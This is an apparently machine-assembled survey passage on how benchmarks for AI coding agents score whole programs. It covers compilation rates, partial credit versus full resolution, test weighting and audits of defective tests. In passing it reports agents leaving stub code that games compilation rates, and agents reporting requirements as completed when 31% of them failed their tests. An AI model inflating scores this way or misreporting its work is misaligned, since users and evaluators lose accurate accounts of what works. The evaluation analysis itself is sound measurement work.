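| RepoGenesis | Endpoints in the source code; services that deploy; tests passed | No |
| ScarfBench | Applications that compile; applications that deploy; tests passed | Yes |

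### When later stages score higher

If a benchmark doesn't carry failures forward, a later stage can have a higher score than an earlier one. Suppose the maze game requires four methods and has six tests, four of which check `isFree`. A model that writes only a correct `isFree` scores 25% for methods completed, 25% for methods that run and 67% for tests passed. The last score can be higher because it counts tests, while the first two count methods.

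In RealBench, the test pass rate is sometimes higher than the execution pass rate. On projects with fewer than 500 lines, Qwen3-235B had a test pass rate of 19.81% and an execution pass rate of 16.42% when it wrote each project in one pass. With the full diagrams, the test pass rate is higher in five of the 72 combinations of model, project size and strategy. The scores alone can't show whether the tests happened to concentrate on the parts that worked.

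Li and colleagues state that completion rates are always higher than execution pass rates, but on the same small projects, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B completed 34.60% of the components and had an execution pass rate of 57.31%. A component that doesn't exist can't run, so the two rates can't both be shares of all the required components. The execution pass rate may count only the components that the model wrote, or one of the figures may be wrong.

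In a similar case from RepoGenesis, the Antigravity programming environment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 deployed three of the 22 Python services (13.64%) but had a pass@1 of 19.17%. This would be impossible if tests could pass only on deployed services and pass@1 meant full resolution, as Peng and colleagues define it. However, their figures look more like shares of individual tests. For example, one of their Java scores is 4.57%, which isn't a possible full-resolution rate for the eight Java services with the numbers of attempts they describe. The three Python services with the most tests contain about 30% of all the Python tests, so three working services could be enough for 19.17%.

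A benchmark's test pass rate can also exclude projects that failed at an earlier stage. *PolyCodeEval* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the rate only for projects that build, meaning that they compile and link into a program or pass the equivalent step in their language. Projects that built usually passed most of their tests, but the best system completely solved only 31.0% of the whole-repository tasks. Suppose model X builds all ten projects and passes 60% of the tests in each, while model Y builds only the two easiest and passes 90%. Y has the higher test pass rate, although X produced far more working code. If failed builds count as zero, X scores 60% and Y scores 18%.

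A rate for all tasks shows how much a user can expect from the model, while a rate for only the projects that built helps a developer decide what to improve. Anyone who publishes the second rate should say how many projects it covers.

### When a compilation rate is useful

The best reason to report the compilation rate is that it helps diagnose failures. On PolyCodeEval's tasks that require one missing file, the coding agent Codex outperformed direct generation mainly because more of its projects built. A developer can then work on how the model uses existing interfaces and dependencies instead of on the logic inside each function. Completion measures such as API coverage also help with diagnosis. In RepoGenesis, the Cursor programming environment with GPT-4.1 scored zero on every measure because it kept generating messages that it was about to begin and never saved a file. An API coverage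 of zero points to this kind of failure more clearly than a pass rate of zero, which could have many causes.

Compilation can also distinguish between weak models whose pass rates are all near zero. With the minimum context, JavaBench's five models had an average test-wise pass rate of 3.79%, and three scored zero on every project except Pipe Mania or Inertia. Their class-wise compilation rates still varied widely. On Pipe Mania, the rate was 18% for WizardCoder and 66% for both Phind-CodeLlama and GPT-3.5. This is evidence that some models were better at producing valid Java, but not that they would be better at making a project work if given the missing context.

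Sometimes there are no usable tests. *An Evaluation of Role-Based Multi-Agent Code Generation on Repository-Scale Problems* (Donato, Hagar-Dent and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5 recreate 12 Java projects from written requirements. The original tests couldn't run on the new code because its classes and methods had different names and inputs, so the study measured the share of generated classes that compiled and the code's similarity to the original. The share that compiled was 31% when the model wrote the code directly, 22% when a sequence of agents divided the work, and 40% when agents also reviewed and corrected the result. None of the three setups received compiler error messages, which left plenty of room for these shares to differ.

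A compilation rate ignores everything a model leaves out. For the most complex projects, the reviewing agents produced 38 classes on average, and the sequence without review produced about 62. Their compilation rates were 43% and 25%, so each produced about 16 classes that compiled. Except on the smallest projects, all the systems wrote far less code than the originals contained, and the reviewing agents' versions of the complex projects had about 1% as many lines. If tests aren't available, a compilation rate needs at least a measure of completeness beside it. Donato and colleagues had a language model judge which of the required behaviours appeared in the code, but they stress that this doesn't show whether those behaviours work.

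### When a compilation rate misleads

Any model can raise its compilation rate by writing less. A stub that just returns zero or an empty array rarely causes a compilation error, while a serious attempt has many chances to call something incorrectly. JavaBench's completion check doesn't catch stubs, because they fill in the TODO. To find out how many tests stubs can pass, a benchmark designer can replace every missing method with the simplest code that compiles and run the tests. Tests that pass on this version provide little evidence that a model has written the required behaviour.

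Compilation rate cannot show which model is better once nearly every program compiles, which can happen when models have access to a compiler. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) compared models with and without one. With a compiler, the share of Qwen 3 4B's programs that compiled rose by 79.4 percentage points, to 97.4%, and Llama 3.3 reached 99.9%. The models with a compiler also produced fewer incorrect solutions, so the feedback did more than fix syntax.

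Recent agents can produce large projects that build but fail many of their tests. *RepoMod-Bench* (2026) had four agents modernise 21 existing code repositories. Three agents produced code that built for all 21 and the other did so for 20, but they passed between 30.4% and 48.2% of the tests. On one program, tokei, OpenCode with Claude Opus 4.5 produced a version that built but passed only 3.6% of the tests, while Codex with GPT-5.2 passed all of them.

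A perfect compilation rate can also hide tasks an agent never finished. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) had three coding agents write tests with mock objects in Java and Python. All the code they delivered compiled, but that 100% figure leaves out tasks where an agent ran out of time, which accounted for nearly all the remaining failures. Counting timeouts as failures at every stage would keep the denominator the same and show how often users would get nothing.

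Like a high compilation rate, a high deployment rate doesn't show that code works correctly. In RepoGenesis, GitHub Copilot with GPT-5 mini deployed all eight Java services but had a pass rate of only 4.57%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it deployed five of the eight but had a pass rate of 21.45%. Choosing between the two models by deployment rate would have meant picking the one with the much lower pass rate.

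Huang, Liu and Chi (2026) show in *Recompilation Is Not Enough* that code can compile and still behave incorrectly. They used a language model to repair decompiled C, which is source code that a tool reconstructs from a compiled program, for 104 command-line utilities from GNU Coreutils. The model first used compiler errors to try to make each program compile, then used failed tests to correct its behaviour in up to three rounds. In the end, 91 programs passed their tests, four compiled but failed them, and nine still didn't compile.

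Of the 95 programs that compiled, 91 also passed, but these totals describe the programs after the repairs that followed failed tests. They don't show how many would have passed when they first compiled, so they may make compilation look like a better guide to passing than it is. The utility `cut`, which extracts parts of each line of text, compiled and passed a few simple checks but only two of its five official tests. It produced wrong output and reported success or failure incorrectly. After two more rounds of repair, it passed all five. Both versions would count equally toward a compilation rate.

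## Combining many test results into one score

Running a project's tests produces a list of passes and failures. The benchmark turns this list into a score for the project, then combines the project scores into one figure for the model. The method used at either step can change which model ranks higher.

### Three ways to score a project

A benchmark can score each project by its test pass rate, by whether it passes every test, or by whether its pass rate reaches a threshold, such as 95%.

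Suppose two models each write four projects, and every project has 100 tests.

| Model | Tests passed in each project | Mean test pass rate | Projects with at least 95% | Fully resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100, 100, 40, 40 | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Y | 96, 96, 96, 96 | 96% | 100% | 0% |

Model X suits someone who needs finished programs and can throw away the failures, while Model Y may suit a programmer willing to repair a few faults in every project. The full resolution rate can't be higher than the mean test pass rate, because every fully resolved project counts as 100% in that mean, but it can be anywhere below it.

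### How the number of tests affects full resolution

If a model passes each test with probability p and its failures are independent, it passes all n tests of a project with probability p^n. The median E2E-SWE project has 38 hidden tests, so a model with p = 0.98 fully resolves it 0.98^38, or 46%, of the time. The median ProgramBench task has 770 tests, so even a model with p = 0.995 fully resolves it only 2% of the time.

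| Chance of passing each test | All of 38 tests | At least 95% of 38 | All of 770 tests | At least 95% of 770 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 95% | 14% | 43% | 0% | 51% |
| 98% | 46% | 82% | 0% | 100% |
| 99.5% | 83% | 98% | 2% | 100% |
| 99.9% | 96% | 100% | 46% | 100% |

To resolve nearly half of the longer suites, a model can fail only one test in a thousand, compared with one in fifty for the shorter suites. Full-resolution scores from two benchmarks are therefore hard to compare unless their test suites are similar in length. Results for projects within a benchmark can be hard to compare for the same reason. A tenth of E2E-SWE's projects have 21 tests or fewer, and a tenth have 96 or more. With a 98% chance of passing each test, the model would resolve a project with 21 tests 65% of the time and one with 96 tests 14% of the time.

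A 95% threshold allows one failure in a suite of 38 tests and 38 failures in a suite of 770. In a long suite, chance variation largely averages out, so a model that passes each test with 98% probability nearly always clears the threshold, and a model at 90% almost never does. The threshold can't separate a model at 98% from one at 99.9%, because both nearly always clear it.

### When failures come in groups

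A single fault often causes several tests to fail. In the maze game, a faulty `isFree` makes both the wall test and the move test fail. *NL2Repo-Bench* attributes a significant portion of its failures to import errors, where one file can't load another. If an agent omits the file that marks a folder as a Python package, every test that imports the package may fail, even if the package's code is correct.

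When tests fail in groups, the same number of failures falls on fewer projects, so full resolution is higher for a given test pass rate. Suppose the 770 tests form 77 independent groups of ten, and the tests in each group always pass or fail together. If each test has a 99.5% chance of passing, the chance of passing all 770 is 0.995^77, or 68%, compared with 2% if every test were independent.

Differences in difficulty between projects have a similar effect. A model that passes each test with a probability of 0.999 in half of the projects and 0.991 in the other half still averages 99.5%, but it fully resolves about 23% of the projects. The projects in ProgramBench differ widely in difficulty. Yang and colleagues found that models did best on small tools such as fzf and gron and worst on large systems such as FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter, and that the order of difficulty was much the same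 for every model.

Published results give a rough idea of how far real failures are from independent. If r is the test pass rate and f is the share of projects fully resolved, then

`n = ln(f) / ln(r)`

is the number of independent tests per project that would produce both figures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 39.9% of the tests in NL2Repo-Bench with its standard scaffold and completed three of the 104 projects, which gives an n of about four. With even 20 independent tests per project, a model with that pass rate would practically never finish one. The three completed projects were probably much easier than the rest.

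Catasta (2026), in *ViBench 2.0*, reports results much closer to independence. Agents build 17 web products through a series of 241 feature requests. A second agent then uses each finished product in a browser, following an average of 32 test plans per product (544 in total). The three strongest of nine models passed up to 98% of the plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. If both figures belong to the same model, n is about 21. At this level of reliability, the remaining failures seem to be spread over many products.

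### The case against partial credit

Ding and colleagues give no partial credit in E2E-SWE, partly because a single missing behaviour can make software unusable. For example, a maze game that can't load a maze is useless to a player, even if it passes every test that starts from a built-in maze.

They also object that a test pass rate depends on how the designer divided the behaviour into tests. Suppose a game passes the wall test and the win test but fails a third test, so it scores 67%. If the designer replaces the wall test with ten tests of ten different walls, the same game passes 11 of 12 tests and scores 92%. Full resolution is zero both times. Splitting one test into several changes full resolution only if the new tests check something that the old one didn't.

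Their third reason is that full resolution gives every project equal weight, but partial credit can do this too. NL2Repo-Bench averages the projects' test pass rates, so a project with many tests counts no more than one with few. This objection to partial credit applies only to benchmarks that pool the tests from all projects.

The argument about unusable software is strong for central behaviours but weak for minor ones. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with the AI evaluation organisation METR, an agent rebuilds a program that it can run but not read, as in ProgramBench. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need between two and 17 weeks. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only one that concerned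 a rarely used command for changing dates. Epoch AI describes the task as solved in the main text but explains in a footnote that it isn't solved under the benchmark's strict rule.

Few users of gotree would mind this failure, but it counts the same under full resolution as a program that doesn't start. A designer could avoid this by marking the essential tests before running any models, requiring a program to pass all of them, and giving partial credit for the rest. But someone has to judge which tests are essential, and different users need different features.

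Full resolution is also more sensitive than partial credit to defective tests. If one of 38 tests is wrong, a correct project loses less than 3% of its partial credit but all of its credit under full resolution.

### What partial credit can show

In ProgramBench's results of May 2026, all nine models scored zero under full resolution. The 95% threshold separated them only slightly. Claude Opus 4.7 reached it on 3.0% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 on 2.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1.6%. The other six never reached it. The top two models differed by one task.

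The test pass rates differed much more. They also showed that the choice of programming language affects the result, which full resolution would have missed because it stays at zero. When Yang and colleagues required the agents to use a different language from the original program's, partly to stop them from reproducing code they had seen in training, both Claude Opus models scored lower and all three GPT models scored 4.2% higher. This suggests that models don't always choose the language well.

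Yang and colleagues warn that the test pass rate is meaningful only for comparing models. It doesn't reliably show how much of a program works, and one failed test can indicate a fundamental flaw. A model with a pass rate of 80% may therefore be better than one with 60%, but that doesn't mean 80% of its program works.

In the original NL2Repo-Bench results from 2025, test pass rates ranged from 13.8% to 40.2%, while the number of completed projects ranged from one to five out of 104. Claude Sonnet 4 completed the most projects, two more than Claude Sonnet 4.5, although its test pass rate was lower, at 37.0%. A difference of two projects in a single run is too small to show that Claude Sonnet 4 was better at completing projects.

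The test pass rate depends on how the grader runs the tests. Python's pytest tool loads the test files before running any tests, and by default an error while loading stops the whole run. A few faulty imports could therefore reduce a mostly working project's score to zero, so NL2Repo-Bench changed this default to let the remaining tests run.

Full resolution can also make steady progress look sudden. On ViBench 2.0's public products, the share of fully working builds rose from 3% to 53% across three releases of one model family. If each product had 32 independent test plans, raising the chance of passing each plan from 90% to 98% would produce almost the same rise, since 0.9^32 is 3% and 0.98^32 is 52%. The failure rate on individual plans would fall from 10% to 2%. Catasta uses the benchmark to choose models for Replit, a platform where people build software without writing code. The share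 of fully working builds is the relevant measure for these users, because they may be unable to repair even a small fault. Someone trying to predict the next model's score would learn more from the failure rate on individual plans.

### Reporting several scores, or grading by feature

A benchmark can report several of these measures. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a commercial set of 50 tasks modelled on ProgramBench, reports the share of tasks resolved, the share almost resolved, and the average partial score. Vetto also removes tests that repeat one another, so that a model doesn't earn the same credit several times. This partly answers the objection that the score depends on how the behaviour was divided into tests, but a thoroughly tested feature can still count for more than an important one with few tests.

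Grouping tests by feature helps to locate faults, and it can also provide the score. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *NL2Repo-Pro* that a single pass-or-fail verdict on the whole task doesn't show how much of the software works, while a test pass rate can overstate it. Their 150 tasks are based on libraries with a median of 74,000 lines of code, about ten times the median in E2E-SWE. Each feature has its own specification, so a grader can count a feature as working only if it passes all its tests, then report the share of working features.

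If loading, moving and winning each counted once, the maze game with the faulty `move` would score two out of three, no matter how many walls the designer tested. The score still depends on how the designer divides the program into features, but users can understand and dispute a list of features more easily than a list of several hundred tests.

### Results from 2026

The table shows full-resolution results on benchmarks where agents build whole programs.

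| Benchmark | Date of results | Models | Best result | Lowest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViBench 2.0 | November 2026 | 9 | At most 65% | 0% |
| E2E-SWE | October 2026 | 13 | 67.7% (Claude Opus 5) | 11.7% (Gemini 3.6 Flash) |
| NL2Repo-Bench | October 2026 | 13 | 22.1% (Claude Opus 5) | 7.7% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| MirrorCode | June 2026 | Not specified | 56% (Claude Opus 4.7) | Not specified |
| ProgramBench | May 2026 | 9 | 0% | 0% |

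Full resolution separates models less well on NL2Repo-Bench than on E2E-SWE. In the runs by Ding and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 completed 23 of the 104 projects and Claude Fable 5 completed 20, but the other 11 models completed between 8 and 15. The best result in the original paper was five projects. Agents have clearly improved since then, though the two sets of runs used different scaffolds and Ding and colleagues switched off internet access.

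The MirrorCode figure comes from the benchmark's launch, when Claude Opus 4.7 led but every model failed on the most complex tasks, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Epoch AI's leaderboard now leaves out the small programs and gives each attempt up to ten billion tokens and seven days, so its newer scores aren't comparable with those at launch.

ProgramBench's zero scores come from models no newer than Claude Opus 4.7. The E2E-SWE, NL2Repo-Bench and ProgramBench results don't include Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, so they probably understate what the best agents could do by the end of 2026.

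### SWE-CoWork and unfinished assignments

A much-quoted result from November 2026 shows an especially large gap between partial and complete success. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) reports that the two leading models passed about 63% of the tests but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. According to KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed eight of the 101 assignments and Claude Opus 5.5 completed seven.

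In each assignment, these agents modify one of 101 existing repositories rather than build a project from scratch. They work in a simulated company with 26 colleagues. They receive a short handover note and have to find out the rest from colleagues and workplace records, some of which contradict one another. The 8% therefore can't be compared with the 67.7% on E2E-SWE, where agents receive a full specification at the start.

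The 63% refers to fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code and should pass after the change. This is a sensible choice for existing repositories, because an agent could get a high pass rate by changing nothing if the score also included tests that the old code already passed.

Xuan also gave two models, Seed Evolving and GPT-6 Astra, the complete requirements at the start. Their test pass rates rose by about 16 points, but the share of completed assignments didn't change. An assignment that goes from passing six of ten tests to passing eight still counts as unfinished. Together, the two measures show that the agents did more of the work but still didn't finish it, which neither measure would show alone. However, there were only about eight successes to begin with, so chance could hide a gain of a few assignments.

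The results for individual requirements help explain the failures. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements colleagues held, partly because agents didn't follow up when a colleague postponed an answer. Agents also left work incomplete after learning what to do, and 31% of the requirements they reported as completed failed their tests.

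The gap also appears outside simulated companies. Faisal (2026) reports in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* that coding agents averaged 78.1% on a benchmark from the payments company Stripe, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check.

### Weighting tests, tasks and projects

Once each project has a score, the benchmark's designer must decide how much each one counts. Suppose a benchmark contains three programs, one of which is a calendar. Agents rebuild the calendar in three programming languages, which makes three tasks, and each of the other two programs in only one language.

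| Program | Tasks | Tests per task | Lines in the original | Model X passes | Model Y passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze game | 1 | 100 | 500 | 90% | 30% |
| Calendar | 3 | 20 | 1,000 | 40% | 70% |
| Spreadsheet | 1 | 40 | 8,500 | 50% | 60% |

The leader depends on the unit that gets equal weight:

| Equal weight for each | Model X | Model Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 67.0% | 48.0% | X |
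| Task | 52.0% | 60.0% | Y |
| Project | 60.0% | 53.3% | X |
| Line of original code | 51.0% | 59.5% | Y |

Giving every test equal weight favours model X because half the tests belong to the maze game. Giving every task equal weight counts the calendar three times, and weighting by lines of code makes the spreadsheet 85% of the score.

Giving each project equal weight is usually the best default. Several tasks based on one program tend to succeed or fail together, so they give less evidence than the same number of tasks from different programs. RepoZero's 600 tasks, for example, come from only 35 repositories by Ding and colleagues' count. MirrorCode's leaderboard averages over 15 programs, though the agents try each program three times in each of two languages.

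Counting every test equally gives the most influence to the project with the most tests. ProgramBench has 248,853 tests, with between 224 and 14,645 per task. If they were pooled, the largest suite would count 65 times as much as the smallest and make up nearly 6% of the score, compared with 0.5% if all 200 tasks counted equally.

Weighting projects by lines of code accounts for the extra work large ones take and prevents many tiny programs from dominating the average. But line counts also depend on the programming language and the original programmers' style, and one huge project can outweigh the rest. ProgramBench's largest original program, for example, has 2.7 million lines, 313 times the median. A designer who cares about large projects can instead report separate scores for small, medium and large ones, which shows readers at which sizes each model does well.

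NL2Repo-Bench does this, and its results include a pair of models that a different weighting could reverse:

| Model | Up to 1,500 lines (26 projects) | 1,500 to 4,000 lines (46) | Over 4,000 lines (32) | All projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 40.8% | 20.2% | 11.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 35.7% | 21.6% | 12.1% | 22.2% |

Kimi-K2 leads overall only because of the smallest projects. If the three groups averaged 1,000, 2,500 and 10,000 lines per project, weighting the groups by their total lines would put DeepSeek-V3.1 ahead, 15.8% to 15.4%. Both leads are so small that the two models are best treated as about equal on this benchmark.

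JavaBench gives its four projects equal weight. Weighting them by number of tests would raise the five models' mean test-wise pass rate from 27.4% to about 38%, because one project, Inertia, has more than half of the tests and the models did best on it. Equal weighting keeps Inertia from dominating the score, but each project still determines a quarter of it.

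## Checking that the tests are fair and sufficient

A test can reject code that does what the description asks, which makes models look worse than they are, or accept code that doesn't, which makes them look better. Either mistake can change the ranking if it affects some models more than others.

### Rejecting correct code and accepting wrong code

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example of a test that rejects correct code. The task concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. A user had complained that it ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The programmers who fixed this added a function called `get_annotation`, and the benchmark's tests import that function by name. The model receives the old code and the complaint, which doesn't mention the function.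 A model that puts the same logic in a function called `read_hint` repairs the tool but fails the task, because the test file can't load.

The maze game's three tests accept wrong code. Suppose a model writes an `isFree` function that always returns false. The wall test passes because false is the right answer for a wall. The move test passes because the player is supposed to stay put beside the wall. The win test passes because it uses a mock player. The model gets full marks for a game in which the player can never move. A fourth test could catch this by moving the player to a free square and checking the new position.

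A weak test does no harm if another test checks the same behaviour properly. No other test can make up for an unfair one, so under full resolution the risk from unfair tests grows with the number of tests. If 1% of all tests were unfair and scattered at random, about 68% of tasks with 38 tests would contain none, but almost every task with 770 tests would contain at least one. Ding and colleagues similarly point out that whole projects combine many requirements, so the tests can conflict with the description in many places.

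### Why a project's own tests can be unfair

Programmers write tests to maintain one particular codebase, so the tests may call private helpers (functions meant only for the project's own code) or rely on undocumented names. They may also check more than the task describes. In another SWE-bench Verified task, the original programmers had fixed three faults in one mathematical function. The task description mentions only one of them, but the tests check all three.

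NL2Repo-Bench uses the original project's tests and aims to give models a requirements document complete enough to pass them. Annotators run a program that lists every class and function in the project, then describe each one. Python experts check the descriptions against the code. Coding agents then attempt the task, and a senior engineer examines the failed tests and corrects any errors in the document or test environment that caused them. Annotators also remove irrelevant obstacles, such as build scripts that stop if the project has no README file.

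Even so, mismatched function inputs and class attributes remained a common cause of failure. *NL2Repo-Bench* attributes this to agents missing subtle constraints, whereas Ding and colleagues suspect the tasks are at fault. In one experiment, letting Claude Sonnet 4.5 see all the tests while it worked raised its average test pass rate from 40.2% to 59.4% and the number of fully working projects from three to 18. Some of the gain may come from requirements that only the tests revealed, but an agent can also use tests to find ordinary mistakes. Unstated requirements are unlikely to explain most of the failures, because 86 of the 104 projects still failed when the model could see the tests.

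Code can fail many tests just because its modules don't have the names used in the tests. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation*, introduced RAL-Bench, which asks models to write 38 Python projects from short descriptions. On one project, a library for hiding messages inside other files, GPT-5.2 passed 17% of the functional tests when it wasn't given the module names and 67% when it was. This is only one project, but mismatched names were the main reason the code failed. RAL-Bench therefore gives the model the module names for every project.

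For E2E-SWE, Ding and colleagues wrote new tests and consulted the original ones only to learn about intended behaviour and unusual cases. The specification has to state everything the tests check, except what follows from a standard convention, and the tests have to check everything the specification states. If a test depends on a choice that the specification leaves open, the task's author either states the choice or relaxes the test. For example, if a test expects a maze game to reject a damaged maze file with the message "Invalid maze", the specification must give that wording or the test must accept any error message.

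Under this approach, authors may leave out features that they can't test or that would add only trivial requirements, so an agent can pass every test without rebuilding the whole original.

### E2E-SWE's review and audit

Each E2E-SWE task goes through several rounds of review by language models:

1. One reviewer compares the tests with the original project, without seeing the specification. It checks that the tests cover the main features and don't depend on the original's internal structure.
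2. Another reviewer compares the tests with the specification, without seeing the original project. It looks for anything that the tests require but the specification doesn't justify.
3. Coding agents attempt the task. For each failed test, a reviewer decides whether the agent's code breaks a stated requirement or the task is at fault.

A revision agent corrects the specification or the tests after each round. Hiding the original code from the second reviewer is sensible, because someone who knows how a program works can easily overlook a gap in its description.

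Ding and colleagues then audited the finished benchmark by repeating the third step on one run from each of four models, or 744 attempts. Claude Opus 5 judged every failure by reading the specification, the test, the error message and the generated code. In 29 attempts (3.9%), it attributed at least one failure to the task. If those failures were ignored, 16 of these attempts (2.2% of all attempts) would count as solved. The other 13 would still fail because of the models' mistakes.

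Going by the four models' average scores, about 384 of the 744 attempts failed, so a faulty task alone caused roughly 4% of the failures. If the 16 changes were spread evenly, each model would gain four tasks, or 2.2 percentage points. That is nearly as large as the gap between the benchmark's top two models but much smaller than most of the gaps lower in the ranking.

Ding and colleagues warn that the judge may overlook a requirement spread over several parts of a long specification and wrongly attribute the failure to the task. It may also accept a test based on one interpretation of an ambiguous sentence and wrongly attribute the failure to the model. The judge was itself one of the four models being audited. The audit used the same procedure that had guided the repairs, so it could miss the same kinds of defect again. Because the audit covered only failures, it provides no evidence about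 how often the tests accept wrong code.

### OpenAI's audits of two repair benchmarks

In 2024, experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks three times and chose 500 of them for SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these 500 tasks. At least six software engineers examined each task, and they still found material defects in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details, as with `get_annotation`. In 18.8%, they checked behaviour that the description left out. Another 5.1% had other problems.

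The sample was limited to tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. Defective tasks are especially likely to cause repeated failures, so the 59.4% figure is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. If the engineers judged correctly, 16% is a minimum, since the other 362 tasks may contain defects too.

OpenAI describes the 82 defective tasks as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. However, models have since reached a 97% success rate, which leaves only about 15 of the 500 tasks unsolved, so the best system must have passed at least 67 of the defective ones.

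Models may be guessing the unstated details, or they may have memorised them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't clearly specify. The model's reasoning included a rough recollection of when the parameter was added to Django, a framework for building websites. An unfair test can favour a model trained on the original code over an equally skilled one that wasn't.

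OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and software engineers judged 249 broken. The 30% is a share of all the public tasks, but it leaves out any broken tasks that the filter missed.

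The two groups of reviewers disagreed most about tests that let incomplete work pass. The engineers saw this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. If language models tend to overlook weak tests, E2E-SWE's automatic reviewers may have overlooked some too.

### ProgramBench's dummy program

Yang and colleagues had an agent write ProgramBench's tests by running the original programs and recording what they did. They then applied three checks:

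- A test must pass on the original program every time, which removes tests whose results vary from run to run.
- A test must fail on a dummy program, which is a trivially wrong implementation.
- An automatic checker flags weak assertions, which a wrong program could easily satisfy, and the agent revises them.

The table shows weak assertions from early versions of the tests.

| What the test checks | A wrong program that would pass |
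|---|---|
| The `--help` option runs without an error | One that prints no help at all |
| The output of `list` contains an asterisk | One that prints an asterisk and nothing else |
| The output starts with one of two compiler commands | One that prints the wrong command of the two |
| The output contains some data, but the test ignores any error while reading it | One whose output is unreadable |

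Before these checks, the dummy program passed 18.5% of a task's tests on average. Flagging and revising weak assertions reduced this to 3.7%, and Yang and colleagues deleted the tests that it still passed. On the same tasks, four models scored 20 to 30 percentage points lower with the stricter tests. Their order stayed the same, though it might change for models with closer scores.

A dummy program that does nothing exposes only the weakest tests. It would fail all three maze tests, but a game in which nobody can move would pass them. A more demanding check is to put faults into a correct program and see whether the tests fail. Pan and colleagues did this with two faults in each of RAL-Bench's 38 projects, and the functional tests caught all 76. This is reassuring, but it depends on how obvious the faults were, and half of the projects have 11 or fewer functional tests.

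ProgramBench also guards against unfair tests by letting an agent run the original program to find out what it does. Yang and colleagues reviewed all 200 tasks and found no test that used an undocumented option. In five tasks, the output could plausibly depend on details such as how a program rounds numbers, but no test checked them.

The agent that wrote the tests could read the source code, but the agents being tested can't. Some tests may therefore check rare cases that an agent has little reason to try. Yang and colleagues regard finding these cases as part of the challenge. Vetto reports that it found defects when it audited the released tasks, but it also promotes its own version of the benchmark.

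### What line coverage leaves out

Line coverage can reveal a missing test. In the maze game, the only test that calls `move` sends the player towards a wall, so a coverage report would show that the line that changes the player's position never runs.

But coverage shows only that a line ran, not that a test checked its effect. Suppose the designer adds a test that moves the player to a free square but doesn't check where the player ends up. Coverage could now reach 100%, and a model could still pass with an `isFree` that always returns false. A covered line can also be correct for one input and wrong for another, such as a square at the edge of the maze. And coverage is measured on the original program, while a model's program has different lines and special cases that the tests may never reach.

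In a sample of 100 ProgramBench tasks, the generated tests ran 79.7% of the original's lines on average, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests. In 12 projects whose developers had also written tests of outward behaviour, the generated tests averaged 62.2% and the developers' behavioural tests 66.1%. The generated tests' coverage ranged from 13% for Doxygen, which produces documentation from source code, to 85.9% for Miller, which processes tables of data. A perfect score on Doxygen would therefore be much weaker evidence of a complete copy than a perfect score on Miller. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a program can pass every test and still differ from the original on other inputs.

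For E2E-SWE, Ding and colleagues used coverage to find features that the tests had missed, but they didn't try to maximise it. This is reasonable because a coverage target can encourage tests that run many lines of code without checking much.

### How cleaning a benchmark changed its results

In *Scaling Test-Driven Code Generation from Functions to Classes*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) repaired ClassEval's 100 Python classes to create ClassEval-TDD, and compared results before and after. They found incomplete descriptions, wrong data types, skeletons that didn't match the reference solutions, and tests that didn't match the methods they were meant to check. Some tests also relied on files, random numbers or the current time, so their results could change from run to run. The table shows the percentage of classes that each model got completely right, with one attempt per class.

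| Model | Original, holistic | Original, incremental | Repaired, holistic | Repaired, incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45 | 23 | 47 | 46 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 36 | 19 | 45 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 32 | 15 | 33 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 37 | 28 | 43 | 33 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 44 | 37 | 44 | 50 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 47 | 41 | 55 | 53 |
| Qwen3-235B | 42 | 40 | 49 | 48 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25 | 27 | 57 | 59 |

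On the original benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 seemed to do much worse when it wrote a class method by method (incremental synthesis) than when it wrote the whole class at once (holistic synthesis). After the repairs, its incremental score doubled from 23% to 46%, almost equal to its holistic score. Liang and colleagues suggest that incremental synthesis is more sensitive to defects because an error caused by a faulty description stays in the prompt.

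Across all eight models, the average advantage of holistic synthesis fell from 9.8 to 4.9 points. DeepSeek-V3 accounts for more than half of that change. The average for the other seven models fell from 8.0 to 5.4 points, and the advantage didn't shrink for the two Qwen2.5 models. The repairs overturned the conclusion about strategies for DeepSeek-V3 and weakened it for the group.

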